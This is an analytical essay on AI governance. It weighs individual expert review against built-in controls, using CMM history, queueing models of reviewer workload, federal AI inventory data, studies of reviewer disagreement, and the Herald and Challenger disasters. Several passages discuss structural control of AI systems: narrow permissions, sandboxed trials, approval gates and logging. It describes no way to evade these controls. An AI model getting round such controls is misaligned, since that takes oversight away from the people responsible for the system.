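# Individual expert judgement and built-in controls in the governance of many AI systems

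## What does it mean for AI governance to depend on individual experts?

AI governance within an organisation means deciding which AI systems people may build and use, on what conditions, and who is responsible for the results. In its simplest form, a few experts read the proposal for a new system, question the team behind it, test the system, and approve it or send it back. Few people would object to this in an organisation with good reviewers and a handful of systems. When there are dozens or hundreds of systems, people disagree about how much of the checking should move from the reviewers to the software and machines that the systems run on.

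### Definitions

An AI system is a model together with the instructions, data, tools and permissions that someone gives it for a particular use. The model is the trained program, such as a large language model that a company rents from its developer. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) mentions language-learning apps, legal assistants and customer-service agents among the products that companies build on such models. A legal assistant that can only read contracts poses different risks from one that can also email the other side, so they count as two systems even if both run on the same model. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026), which examines a risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, similarly treats the "AI system-in-use" as the thing an organisation has to govern.

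A portfolio is all the AI systems that one organisation is answerable for at a given time. It can grow without anyone buying a new model, because each new use of an existing one adds a system.

A control is any measure meant to prevent, detect or limit a harmful outcome, whether a person or a machine carries it out. Examples include a reviewer's signature and a program that blocks outgoing emails containing a bank account number.

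A factory can protect its workers from a metal press in two ways. It can hang up a sign asking them to keep their hands clear, or it can fit a guard with a switch, so that the press stops when anyone opens the guard. The sign works if a worker reads it, remembers it and heeds it, in the last hour of a night shift as well as the first. The guard works whether or not the worker is thinking about safety. (It also does a good deal less than an experienced foreman, who might notice that the floor is wet.)

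The quality of person-dependent governance rests on particular people noticing, remembering, judging and insisting. With a built-in control, the infrastructure that a system is built or run on enforces the rule, so it applies even if nobody remembers it. Suppose a company decides that no AI system may refund a customer more than £200 unless an employee agrees. The company can put this rule in a policy document and train people on it, or it can set up its payment service to reject any larger refund that arrives from an AI system without a recorded approval.

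A written procedure still counts as person-dependent on this definition, because writing a rule down doesn't make anyone follow it. A built-in control may well rely on a person's judgement too. The payment service only ensures that an employee has judged whether a £500 refund is fair, and people had to choose the £200 figure. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) proposes automatic policies for AI systems that act on their own. Compliance officers would choose each policy from a library of templates and set its parameters, a task that "requires governance judgment but not programming".

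### An example firm

A hypothetical firm has three expert reviewers and starts with ten AI systems, including one that answers customers, one that drafts contracts and one that sorts invoices. The reviewers know all ten. They remember that the invoice tool once paid the same supplier twice, that the contract tool's vendor changes its model without much notice, and that one product manager always describes the risks as small. The firm's governance is good because these three people are good at their jobs, and hardly any of what they know is written down.

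If the portfolio grows to 120 systems while the number of reviewers stays at three, and they divide the work evenly, each is responsible for 40 systems instead of three or four. They also have to review the changes that teams make to systems already in use. If one reviewer then resigns, the firm loses a third of its reviewing capacity and perhaps most of its knowledge of 40 systems.

### Where the complaint about heroics comes from

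Software engineers were debating this kind of dependence long before there were AI portfolios. In *Characterizing the Software Process*, Humphrey (1987) sorted software organisations into five levels according to how well they controlled their own work. Humphrey wrote that organisations at the lowest level may have formal procedures, but no mechanism ensures that anyone uses them. The best test, according to Humphrey, was to watch such an organisation in a crisis. If it dropped its procedures and went back to simply writing and testing code, it was probably at the lowest level. Humphrey explained that design and code reviews do not appear to help ship the product, so they seem expendable to people who have not yet experienced the consequences of skipping them.

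The institute developed these levels into the Capability Maturity Model, or CMM. The first version, *Capability Maturity Model for Software* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1991), already says that when a project in an undisciplined organisation succeeds, it is generally through "the heroic efforts of a dedicated team", and that the organisation can repeat the success only if the same individuals are free for the next project. *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993) attributes success at the bottom level to "the competence and heroics of the people in the organization". When a project runs late, such organisations cut reviews and testing, among other things. A capable and forceful manager can sometimes resist these shortcuts, but the organisation loses that steadying influence when the manager leaves.

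So the complaint was never that heroes do bad work. It was that an organisation cannot plan on having them.

Anyone who cites the CMM in favour of built-in controls should be careful, because they share its diagnosis but not its remedy. The CMM mostly prescribed better-organised people, with documented processes, training, realistic schedules and managers who track commitments. Humphrey wanted a product assurance group with its own line to senior management to check that staff did the work as planned, and thought it would generally need to be 5% to 10% of the size of the development organisation. The CMM uses automation chiefly at the top of its scale, to gather data about the process.

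James Bach, a process specialist at the software company Borland, disputed both this diagnosis and the whole model behind it. Bach (1994), in *The Immaturity of CMM*, objected that the model had no formal theory behind it and only vague empirical support, since its success stories would fit other models equally well. By its standards Microsoft and Borland were at the bottom level, yet Bach counted both among the most innovative firms in the industry. He also treated heroism as a strength, though others used the word as an insult. In the companies he knew, it meant taking the initiative to solve ambiguous problems, which no defined process could do for people. He pointed out that nobody has taught people to play good chess as a series of unambiguous steps, and that software problems are surely at least as complex. Bach (1995), in *Enough About Process, What We Need Are Heroes*, made the same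 case, and his later summary of that article adds that nobody can compel a person to solve an ambiguous problem.

Curtis, who co-wrote the model, responded to the 1994 attack in *A Mature View of the CMM*. He wrote that the model was meant to augment talent, never to replace it. He added that peer reviews are extremely effective but are among the first things projects drop when their schedules are absurdly short.

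Bach and Curtis both used as evidence an IBM air traffic control project for the Federal Aviation Administration that had got into serious trouble. Bach had heard from a member of a government audit team that IBM scored high on maturity, and concluded that the scores meant little. Curtis cited IBM officials who admitted in the business press that they had bypassed many of their own standard processes to meet an unrealistic deadline. If Curtis is right, the processes were not to blame, but the model looks weaker, because a highly rated organisation did under pressure exactly what Humphrey thought marked out the lowest-rated ones. This suggests that people stop following written procedures even in organisations that take them seriously, though it is only one case, known from a conversation and some press reports.

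Part of the quarrel was over the word "hero". Lott (1994) complained in *Heroes in the software process*, a post to an online discussion group that summer, that people were talking past each other, and listed several kinds of hero. One knows the problem so well that they spot a bad requirement almost as soon as it appears. Another understands the release rules and the reasons for them. A third simply works 80-hour weeks. The example firm should want to stop relying on the 80-hour weeks, but it is much less obvious that it should want to stop relying on the person who spots the bad requirement. An attack on "heroics" can easily cover both.

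### The argument about AI

Applied to AI, the case against depending on individual experts comes to three claims:

1. Expert review does not keep pace with the portfolio.
2. Procedures that rely on people erode under deadlines.
3. Built-in controls do better on both counts.

People often treat it as one claim that reviewers cannot keep up with many systems, that deadlines lead firms to skip checks, and that built-in controls would do better. Each could be true without the others. Reviewers could fall behind even without deadlines, and a firm with only ten systems could skip checks to meet a launch date. Even if reviewers are both overloaded and rushed, hiring more of them or building fewer systems might work better than built-in controls. The claim about built-in controls is a comparison, so it needs evidence about how many failures they stop, how often people bypass them and what they miss.

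In *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*, published in Communications of the ACM, the engineer Rahul Chandel describes a messaging platform that sent two million notices a second across 47 national markets. Each new algorithm required weeks of legal and compliance review. Chandel proposes encoding the rules in the system itself. He reports better reliability and traceability than with manual review, but gives no figures comparing the two.

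*Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) goes further, citing a case in which attackers moved from one computer to another in 27 seconds. It calls intervening in that time "an architectural impossibility" for a process that requires a person to notice, evaluate, escalate and act. This seems right about stopping an action already under way, but it has little bearing on whether the example firm should launch a new customer-service system, because the firm does not have to decide that within seconds.

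*You Cannot Inspect Safety Into a System*, a post on a European Commission community site, draws on the statistician W. Edwards Deming, who told manufacturers to stop depending on inspection to achieve quality. The post argues that inspection capacity never grows as fast as deployment. Its author is also promoting a product that works on the internal states of models. A reader replied that mature high-stakes industries have tended to end up with several layers of safety, including inspection.

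DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, offers another argument for the same conclusion. A scientist who quietly loosens a safety check knowingly risks their career. An AI system has no career to lose, so whatever restrains it has to come from its surroundings: narrow permissions, trial runs away from shared systems, independent approval of sensitive actions, logs, and a way to undo mistakes. If this is correct, it applies as much to a firm with one AI system as to a firm with 120. DeBardeleben accepts that much of this is ordinary operations safety under a new name, and presents it as a way to reduce risk, without guaranteeing that any given action is safe.

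The closest available first-hand evidence is in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (Stolze and Strässle, 2026), which reports interviews with five software practitioners about code written with AI. One said that reviewing such code typically takes three to four times as long as generating it. Another said that any rule that matters must go into the automatic checks, but that person and one other warned that teams cannot formalise every assumption in advance. Five interviews about code are thin support for a claim about whole portfolios of AI systems, but the practitioners' experience is consistent with the argument.

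### The opposing view

The main objection to built-in controls is that good governance consists mostly of judgement, which nobody can write down in advance. A reader commenting on Chandel's article argued that ethical and legal reasoning depends on context and people often contest it, so encoding it in fast-moving software ignores the ambiguity. Chandel replied that he had in mind routine compliance, such as fraud detection and transaction monitoring, and that decisions about medical coverage or criminal justice need a person. His reply narrows the dispute considerably, to how much of an organisation's governance is routine and how much needs a person to decide.

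Even advocates of built-in controls leave much to human judgement. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) proposes routing every action an AI system takes in the world through a structural checkpoint, but calls this necessary, not sufficient, for good governance. In *Scaling AI with Adaptive Governance*, Lanzolla, Pagani and Tucci (2026) tell managers that ad hoc attention is inadequate once they scale up AI, and that they should embed controls in everyday workflows. They also insist that human judgement is central even where the rules are explicit. Their example is a lender that ran 100 existing client files through each new lending model and had relationship managers compare its recommendations with their own. Where the two differed, the model's developers had to work out whether the model had found a real pattern or was responding to quirks in the data. A rule written beforehand could probably not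 have settled that question.

*Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) takes the objection furthest. It proposes putting more effort into developing people's capacity, throughout society, to notice when a system has exceeded reasonable bounds, and less into ever more complex external controls. This approach is attractive because trained people can adapt to a new technology, whereas somebody has to keep updating a technical control. But the paper starts from the premise that directly supervising every algorithmic decision is nearly impossible, so it agrees with advocates of external controls about the limits of case-by-case review and disagrees with them about the remedy.

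David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, partly agrees with both positions. He left the company in 2026 and said that its sprint from launch to launch leaves too little room for care, which supports the claim about deadlines. But according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he sees the problem as one of culture rather than a missing rule. OpenAI says that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. If Robinson's diagnosis applied to the example firm, built-in controls might help less than their advocates expect, because the same hurried people would choose the rules and decide when to waive them.

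## Why does case-by-case expert review fall behind as AI systems multiply?

Whether expert review can keep up with a firm's AI systems depends partly on how much review work the systems create and how many hours the reviewers have. If the firm keeps adding systems and changes nothing else, its reviewers will fall behind, and delays will start well before they run out of hours. Comparing workload with available hours also suggests several remedies, some of which don't involve built-in controls.

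### The workload

Let *N* be the number of AI systems, *c* the number of changes per system per month that need a review, *h* the hours that one review takes, and *H* the hours per month that the experts have for reviewing. Engineers call the share of those hours that the work uses up the utilisation, *u*:

*u* = (*N* × *c* × *h*) / *H*

Suppose each system in the example firm has two changes a month that need review, such as a new data source or a new version of the vendor's model. If each review takes five hours, each system needs ten hours of review a month. The firm's three reviewers each have 100 hours a month for reviews, or 300 in total. Ten systems would use a third of that time, 27 would use 90%, and 30 would use all of it.

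With 120 systems, the firm needs 1,200 hours of review a month but has only 300. Its teams submit 240 changes a month and the reviewers finish 60, so the backlog grows by 180 every month. To stop that growth, the firm would need 12 reviewers, or it would have to cut each review from five hours to an hour and a quarter and accept that hurried reviewers may miss problems.

These inputs are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If each system changed once a quarter instead of twice a month, the same three people would have enough hours to review 180 systems. The number of changes matters as much as the number of systems, but firms are more likely to know how many systems they have.

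### Why delays start early

Review requests arrive at uneven intervals. Reviewers who are busy 90% of the time have little slack, so they take a long time to recover from a busy week, even though they might seem to be coping.

The simplest model has one reviewer who takes requests in order. Requests arrive at random, and review lengths vary randomly around an average. In the long run, the queue must grow from four cases to five as often as it shrinks from five to four, or it would drift in one direction. If *u* is the fraction of time the reviewer is busy, each queue length is therefore *u* times as likely as the length one case shorter. The average number of cases, including the one under review, is then *u*/(1 − *u*). A new request has to wait for all of them, so the average wait is *u*/(1 − *u*) times the length of an average review. This factor is 0.5 when the reviewer is busy a third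 of the time and 9 when the reviewer is busy 90% of the time.

Suppose each reviewer in the example firm spends five hours of each working day on reviews, so one review takes a day. The table shows the average wait in working days under two arrangements, one in which each reviewer looks after a third of the systems and one in which all three take cases from a shared queue.

| Systems | Hours needed per month | Utilisation | Wait, separate queues | Wait, shared queue |
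|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 33% | 0.5 days | under 0.1 days |
| 20 | 200 | 67% | 2 days | 0.4 days |
| 27 | 270 | 90% | 9 days | 2.7 days |
| 29 | 290 | 97% | 29 days | 9.4 days |
| 30 | 300 | 100% | grows without limit | grows without limit |
| 120 | 1,200 | 400% | grows without limit | grows without limit |

Going from 27 systems to 29 adds 7% to the work but more than triples the wait for review. A manager who watches only whether the reviewers are getting through their cases would not notice the problem until quite late.

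The model's assumptions could make its estimated waits too long or too short. If every review took exactly five hours, the waits with separate queues would halve. If requests came in clumps, the waits would be longer. If a vendor replaced the AI model behind all 27 systems on the same day, the three reviewers would need nine working days for the resulting reviews alone. The model also assumes that every team waits its turn, which is optimistic when teams have launch dates to meet.

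When reviewers share one queue, cases wait much less time, but a case may go to someone who does not know the system. For example, the reviewer who remembers that an invoice tool once paid a supplier twice may not be the one who reviews its next change. The firm can instead send each case to the reviewer who knows the system, but this is slower than sending it to whoever is free.

Some delays don't depend on workload. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science, eight of whose organisations had a board that reviewed algorithms. One of these boards, in government, met quarterly, so a proposal submitted at a random time would wait about six weeks on average for the next meeting, even if the board had nothing else on its agenda.

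### Interactions between systems

The count so far treats each system separately, but two systems that are harmless alone can cause trouble together. The customer-service system might promise a refund that the invoice system then pays twice. With *N* systems there are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten systems make 45 pairs and 120 systems make 7,140. At an hour per pair, the three reviewers would need about two years to review each pair once.

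This number overstates the problem. Most pairs never interact, because neither system receives the other's output or changes anything that the other uses. If each of the 120 systems exchanges data with three others, only 180 pairs need attention, and that number grows in proportion to the number of systems. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) similarly write in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that AI systems with few connections to others probably pose less severe risks.

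But someone has to know which 180 pairs they are. Kolt and colleagues also point out that systems built on the same underlying model can fail together even if they never exchange data, because a small defect in the model spreads to everything built on it. A list of data connections would not reveal this risk.

The firm may also control only one system in a pair. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) examine AI agents, which plan and act in repeated steps. They write that when one company's agents deal with another's, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls can reach. More reviewers would not help much with those failures.

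### How large are real portfolios?

The US federal government publishes an unusually detailed count of its AI systems. Every year, civilian agencies report their AI "use cases", each roughly equivalent to one system, to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which is part of the White House.

The federal inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 AI use cases. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the growth over 2024 at 105%, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69%. GovExec started from a lower total for 2024, probably an early one. BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* noted that the departments of Transportation and Education were missing from that year's consolidated list.

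Even 69% overstates how quickly AI use grew. NASA, which accounts for more than a quarter of the increase, went from 18 use cases to 425, but a spokeswoman attributed this in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* to fuller reporting rather than any major change in use. The total also includes many pilots, and about 9% of the list is retired systems. But it leaves out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) did not require agencies to list every use of certain off-the-shelf commercial products unless the use was "high-impact".

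The average large agency reported 211 use cases, up from 114 a year earlier, according to Brookings. At the example firm's rates, which are not the agencies' own, 211 systems would need 2,110 hours of review a month, enough work for 21 reviewers.

It is hard to tell whether the agencies are falling behind. They must document testing, monitoring and other safeguards for high-impact uses, in which AI is the principal basis for a decision or action. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information. The agencies may have skipped the checks, or they may only have failed to record them. A year earlier, OMB had given 206 use cases an extra year to comply. According to BABL AI, the agencies had cited difficulties with independent evaluations and impact assessments, among other things. The missing information and the extensions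 are both consistent with a shortage of expert time, but neither proves it. NASA, which has 425 entries, told FedScoop that all of its use cases had completed an impact assessment, so an agency with that many entries can apparently assess them all, at least at some depth.

Hiring has not grown with the inventory. Brookings counted 318 AI-related federal job listings in 2024, but only 160 listings for full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise between the start of 2025 and its report in April 2026. Few of these jobs would have been for reviewers, so the figures are a better indication of the general supply of expertise than of the state of review teams.

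Evidence from companies is thinner, and comes mostly from asking people whether they feel short-staffed. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, from the privacy and AI governance association IAPP and the software vendor Credo AI, draws on a spring 2024 survey of more than 670 people. Of these, 77% said their organisations were working on AI governance, 37% reported too few AI resources for their governance work, and 31% reported a shortage of qualified AI professionals. Each shortage was therefore reported by a minority of respondents, although many organisations' portfolios of AI systems will have grown since then.

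According to the same report, AI governance staff often come from privacy teams, which seem to be shrinking. ISACA (2026), an association for IT audit and security professionals, found in its privacy survey that the median team had gone from eight people to five in a year. None of these surveys measured how many systems each reviewer covers or how long a review takes, and both figures are needed for the utilisation formula.

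### When a reviewer leaves

When a small team is working near capacity, losing one reviewer can create a backlog that lasts for months. Suppose one of the example firm's three reviewers resigns when the firm has 27 systems. Teams submit 54 changes a month, but the two remaining reviewers can handle only 40, so utilisation rises from 90% to 135%. If it takes three months to find a replacement, 42 reviews pile up. The full team can do only six more reviews a month than come in, so it needs another seven months to clear the backlog.

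That assumes the new person works as quickly as the old one, which is unlikely. The old reviewer may have needed only five hours because they already knew the system and which of the team's assurances to doubt. A newcomer has to learn this, and the firm will discover some of it only when something goes wrong. Good records help, but writing them takes time away from reviewing, and reviewers already at 90% of capacity have little to spare.

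The federal government may have run into this problem. Brookings notes that agencies had hired many AI specialists less than a year before the staff cuts of early 2025, and that employees still on probation are easier to dismiss. Brookings could not establish how many of these specialists left. Contractors were also involved in 72% of the fully deployed use cases whose origin is listed in the inventory, so some of the knowledge needed to review them is probably outside the agencies.

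### Experts disagree with each other

Two experts who judge the same case often reach different answers, so the result of a review depends partly on who does it. The arithmetic leaves out this variation because every expert's hour counts the same in it.

*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes a test at an insurance company. Executives wrote up realistic examples of the cases the company's underwriters normally handled, and the underwriters independently set a premium for each one. The executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55% of the pair's average. If one underwriter asked for $9,500, the other might well ask for $16,700.

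The machine learning conference NeurIPS ran a similar test on its reviewers in 2014. It sent 166 papers, about a tenth of all submissions, to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed about 26% of the papers, and that each rejected about half of those the other accepted. They agreed mostly about which papers were bad.

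NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, when it was receiving about five times as many submissions as the first time. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, found that the committees disagreed about 23% of the papers. This is evidence against the view that review must get less consistent as it grows. The conference recruited far more reviewers, and its decisions were about as consistent as before, though they were not very consistent either time.

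The measurement of expert agreement closest to AI governance comes from AI safety research. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked ten safety researchers to score research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, other researchers shared a researcher's preference between two proposals only 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. After discussion, agreement reached 68% among judgements in which the researcher was strongly confident.

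Discussion alone did not raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards, slightly lower than before. Agreement improved only for confident judgements, which made up less than a fifth of the comparisons.

Baig and colleagues also used recordings to identify why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. More time might fix both problems. But an extra hour of reading would not settle the 23% of disagreements that came from different expectations about how AI techniques would behave, or the 21% that came from different views about what makes a proposal valuable.

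These percentages may be worse than a firm should expect. A reader of *TASTE* objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and the study's timetable confirms this, with 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and an hour to discuss them. A five-hour review of a working system gives an expert much more information.

Disagreement between reviewers makes the obvious fixes harder, although it does not by itself make review fall behind, since it can be just as bad with ten systems. If the example firm had two experts review every change independently, its three reviewers would reach capacity at 15 systems instead of 30. If it hired nine more people, it would have to get 12 people to apply the same standard, whereas three can probably do that by talking to each other.

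### How a firm could keep up

The most direct way to keep up is to hire more reviewers. The number needed grows in proportion to the number of systems, so if 27 systems need three reviewers, 270 need 30. Twelve reviewers who share a queue for 108 systems are exactly as busy as three who share one for 27, but the average wait drops from 2.7 working days to about half a day because someone is more likely to be free. A firm that makes money from each new system can treat review as one of its costs.

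Hiring fails when qualified people are scarce, or when the firm doesn't want to pay for them. The second is a choice, and it should not pass for a law of nature. Relying on volunteers is another choice. Five of the eight boards in the interviews by Hadley and colleagues used them, and one participant said that it was hard to get timely work from people whose main job was something else. (Two others had more volunteers than they needed.)

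Sorting cases by risk does more for less money. If 15 of the 120 systems are high-risk and get the full five hours for each change, while the other 105 get half an hour, the total is 255 hours a month, or 85% of the three reviewers' available time. Both finance boards that Hadley and colleagues describe seem to work this way. They review everything, but examine riskier cases in more depth, and their members serve as part of their jobs.

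Sorting by risk stops working once more than 20 of the 120 systems are high-risk. About 12% of use cases in the federal inventory are high-impact, which would be 14 or 15 out of 120, but they are spread very unevenly across agencies. According to GovExec, Veterans Affairs has 215 of the 445 high-impact use cases, which is more than the average large agency's total number of use cases. Sorting would help little with a portfolio like Veterans Affairs'.

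Sorting also gives people a reason to call systems low-risk. FedScoop reported that agencies presumed 110 use cases to be high-impact and then determined that they were not, and that some agencies removed the label from entries around a 2026 compliance deadline. Brookings found that 32 entries that appeared in both years had lost the higher-risk label, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. The usual reason was that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Some of these changes may well be right, but Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is the principal basis for a decision, and easier to tell whether it plays any part. A firm that wants sorting to save expert time needs a test that non-experts can apply.

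Similar systems can also share a review. If the 120 systems fall into 12 families of ten, each with the same model, vendor and permissions, reviewers can spend five hours on each change to a family and half an hour on how it affects each member. With two changes a month to each family, that comes to 240 hours, or 80% of capacity. However, a fault that a reviewer misses now affects ten systems, which is the danger Kolt and colleagues describe for shared models. Shared review also works only while the systems stay alike, and product teams like to customise them.

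### Could AI do the reviewing?

Kolt and colleagues suggest that automated oversight, despite its shortcomings, may become necessary where manual oversight covers too little. For three people to review 120 systems at 90% utilisation, AI would have to cut the time they spend on each review by more than three-quarters. AI can probably work fast enough, but it will save that time only if its judgements are good enough that the experts don't have to redo them.

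AI models appear to be worse than experts at judging proposals for safety research. Baig and colleagues used their researchers' scores to build a test of 92 pairs of proposals, keeping only pairs where a researcher was strongly confident and saw a clear difference in quality. They estimated that other experts would pick the researcher's preferred proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time. The other models did about as well as chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

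Some of the errors look fixable. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, according to Baig and colleagues. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%, close to the experts' score. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points in either direction.

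AI does much better where its choices can be checked against results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) tested how efficiently models choose experiments on eight AI research problems where each attempt is scored. The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human expert on each task, at about a thirtieth of the cost per run.

Reviewing an AI system involves both kinds of question. An AI reviewer can test thousands of times whether the customer-service system will reveal another customer's address. Deciding whether the firm should let the system discuss a bereaved customer's account at all is closer to choosing between research proposals. AI reviewers could plausibly take over most of the testing, which may be all the firm needs if testing takes up most of the five hours. They would save much less time if most of it is spent arguing about whether a use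 is acceptable.

### When does review fail to scale?

If a portfolio grows by 69% a year, as the federal inventory's reported count did, a firm must every year either add 69% more reviewing hours or cut the time per system by 41%. Sorting and shared reviews can achieve a cut of that size once or twice, but after that most systems are already getting only half an hour, which leaves little time to cut.

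Case-by-case review is most likely to fail in a firm whose AI systems change often, differ from one another and are mostly high-risk, and whose budget for reviewers does not grow with the number of systems. It will fail sooner if reviewers already work close to full capacity, since one resignation or one change to a widely used model is then enough to start a backlog. Three good reviewers could probably keep up for a long time with an insurer's 120 nearly identical document sorters that change twice a year, but probably not with a bank's 40 agents that can all move money.

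A firm can find out which of these it resembles by counting its changes and timing its reviews for a few months. Many apparently have not done this yet. More than half of the respondents to the IAPP survey said that a lack of tangible metrics made it hard to report on AI governance.

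## How do safety procedures erode under deadline pressure?

A team that faces a nine-day wait for a review, and has promised a customer that it will launch in five, will probably look for a way round the wait. It might describe its change as too small to need a review, or ask the reviewer for a quick look instead of the usual five hours. If the launch goes well, the next team in a hurry can cite the shortcut as a precedent.

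Safety engineers have studied for decades how procedures erode in factories, ships and spacecraft. They call it drift when actual practice gradually moves away from the written procedure and towards the limit of safe operation. They have good evidence that drift happens, but much less on how often it ends in an accident.

### Three boundaries and two pressures

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, drew on decades of research at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory to explain why work practices tend to drift in one direction. He pictured all the ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. The first is economic failure, where the work costs more than the organisation can afford. The second is unacceptable workload, where the work takes more effort than staff will put up with. The third is the boundary of functionally acceptable performance, and people who cross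 it may lose control of the work's hazards.

No procedure settles every detail of a job, so people inside these boundaries have a good deal of freedom, which they use to experiment. One worker swaps the order of two steps, and another reads a gauge every two hours instead of every hour. Rasmussen likened these variations to the random movement of molecules in a gas. They would not move practice in any particular direction by themselves, but two pressures favour some of them over others. Managers push for efficiency, which moves practice away from economic failure, and workers look for the least effort, which moves it away from an unacceptable workload. Both pressures therefore move practice towards the limit of safety.

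Suppose a reviewer in the example firm skips the permissions test one busy week because the vendor has only changed how its model phrases things. Nothing goes wrong, and the reviewer saves an hour. The next month the change is slightly bigger, and the reviewer skips the test again. Nobody has decided to lower the standard, and the written procedure still requires the test.

Rasmussen thought safety campaigns can preserve the distance from the limit, but only while somebody keeps them going, because the pressures towards cheaper and easier work never stop. People also have to guess where the limit is. The error margin is the distance between where they think they should stop and where they would actually lose control.

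A shrinking safety margin is hard to notice, especially in well-protected systems. Dangerous plants usually have several layers of protection, so if someone neglects one layer, the others hold and nothing visible happens. How close one person is to an accident then depends on which layers their colleagues have already neglected, and that person may not know. Rasmussen concluded that layered defences are likely to decay systematically wherever pressure to save money dominates.

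Adding more safety margin may not help much, because people adapt to it. Rasmussen cites studies in which road users offset some of the benefit of anti-lock brakes and separate cycle paths by changing how they behaved. He preferred to show people where the limit is and let them practise working near it. He suggested that working close to a known limit may be safer than relying on a large margin that wears away unpredictably.

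### The Herald of Free Enterprise

On 6 March 1987 the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water poured onto the vehicle deck and the ship capsized within minutes. The Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015) puts the death toll at 193. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep in his cabin, and the captain could not see the doors from the bridge.

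Rasmussen traced the Herald accident to decisions in several separate departments and companies, rather than to human error alone. The ship was less stable because the shipyard had added heavy equipment, trucking companies routinely overloaded their lorries, and the ferry company took too many passengers. Operations managers had also transferred the ship to Zeebrugge, where the berth differed from the one at Calais, so the crew had to change how they docked.

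Mr Justice Sheen's formal investigation, published that September, found that the ramp at Zeebrugge could not reach the ferry's upper vehicle deck at high tide. The crew pumped water into the forward tanks to lower the bow, and it was still low when the ship left. An operations manager had told his assistants to get full ships away 15 minutes early. The company's standing orders required the captain to assume that the ship was ready for sea unless somebody reported a problem, so he would hear nothing whether the door was closed or the crew member who should have closed it was asleep.

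Most of these decisions were sensible enough for the person who made them. Lowering the bow let the lorries board, and waiting for fewer reports let captains leave sooner. The danger came from the combination, which nobody was in a position to see. Sailing with the doors open and sailing with a low bow are each less dangerous without the other.

Rasmussen went further and argued that if someone had prevented the mistake that set off such an accident, another mistake would very likely have done so later. This seems too strong. According to Sheen, captains in the fleet had asked for a light on the bridge showing whether the doors were shut, and managers on shore had refused. With that light, the captain would probably have stopped, and the Herald might have gone on sailing early and overloaded for years without sinking. A cheap fix to one layer can be worth having even if the drift continues.

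### Challenger: accepting a little more each time

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets that rubber O-rings should have sealed. NASA had known for years that O-rings were coming back damaged.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan told Columbia Magazine, in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, that she had first expected the Challenger case to involve "amoral, calculating managers" breaking rules to keep to a schedule. In the archives she found people following the rules. She called what had gone wrong the normalisation of deviance, the process by which people come to accept a departure from a safety norm as normal because no disaster has followed.

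Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, summarises how engineers came to accept damage to the space shuttle's O-rings. They had expected no damage. When they found some, they analysed it, concluded that a second ring would hold if the first failed, and accepted the risk. That was the critical decision, because from then on they compared new damage with damage they had already accepted. Each later decision looked small and routine, and the engineers did not notice that the decisions all moved towards accepting more damage.

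The warnings were also less clear at the time than they seem now. When a ring was damaged, the engineers would find a cause, such as a piece of lint, and correct it, and then several flights would have no damage. The worst damage up to that point followed a launch in January 1985, after three nights at around 20°F. Some suspected the cold, but nobody expected another such cold spell, so they did not hurry to collect temperature data. By the middle of 1985 the rings were eroding on every flight. The engineers took this as a sign that they understood the joint, because they had adopted a new way of positioning the rings that they knew would increase erosion. NASA kept launching, which outsiders later found incredible.

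The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting because unprecedented cold was forecast. The deadline had its clearest effect on how they prepared their case. Ground crews would start filling the fuel tank at 12:30 a.m., and draining it would be expensive, so the engineers scheduled a conference call for 8:15 p.m. They divided up the charts and faxed each one as they finished it, without reading the whole set together. The charts contradicted each other. They included a recommendation against launching below 53°F, but also evidence of damage at 75°F and data suggesting that the rings would hold at 30°F.

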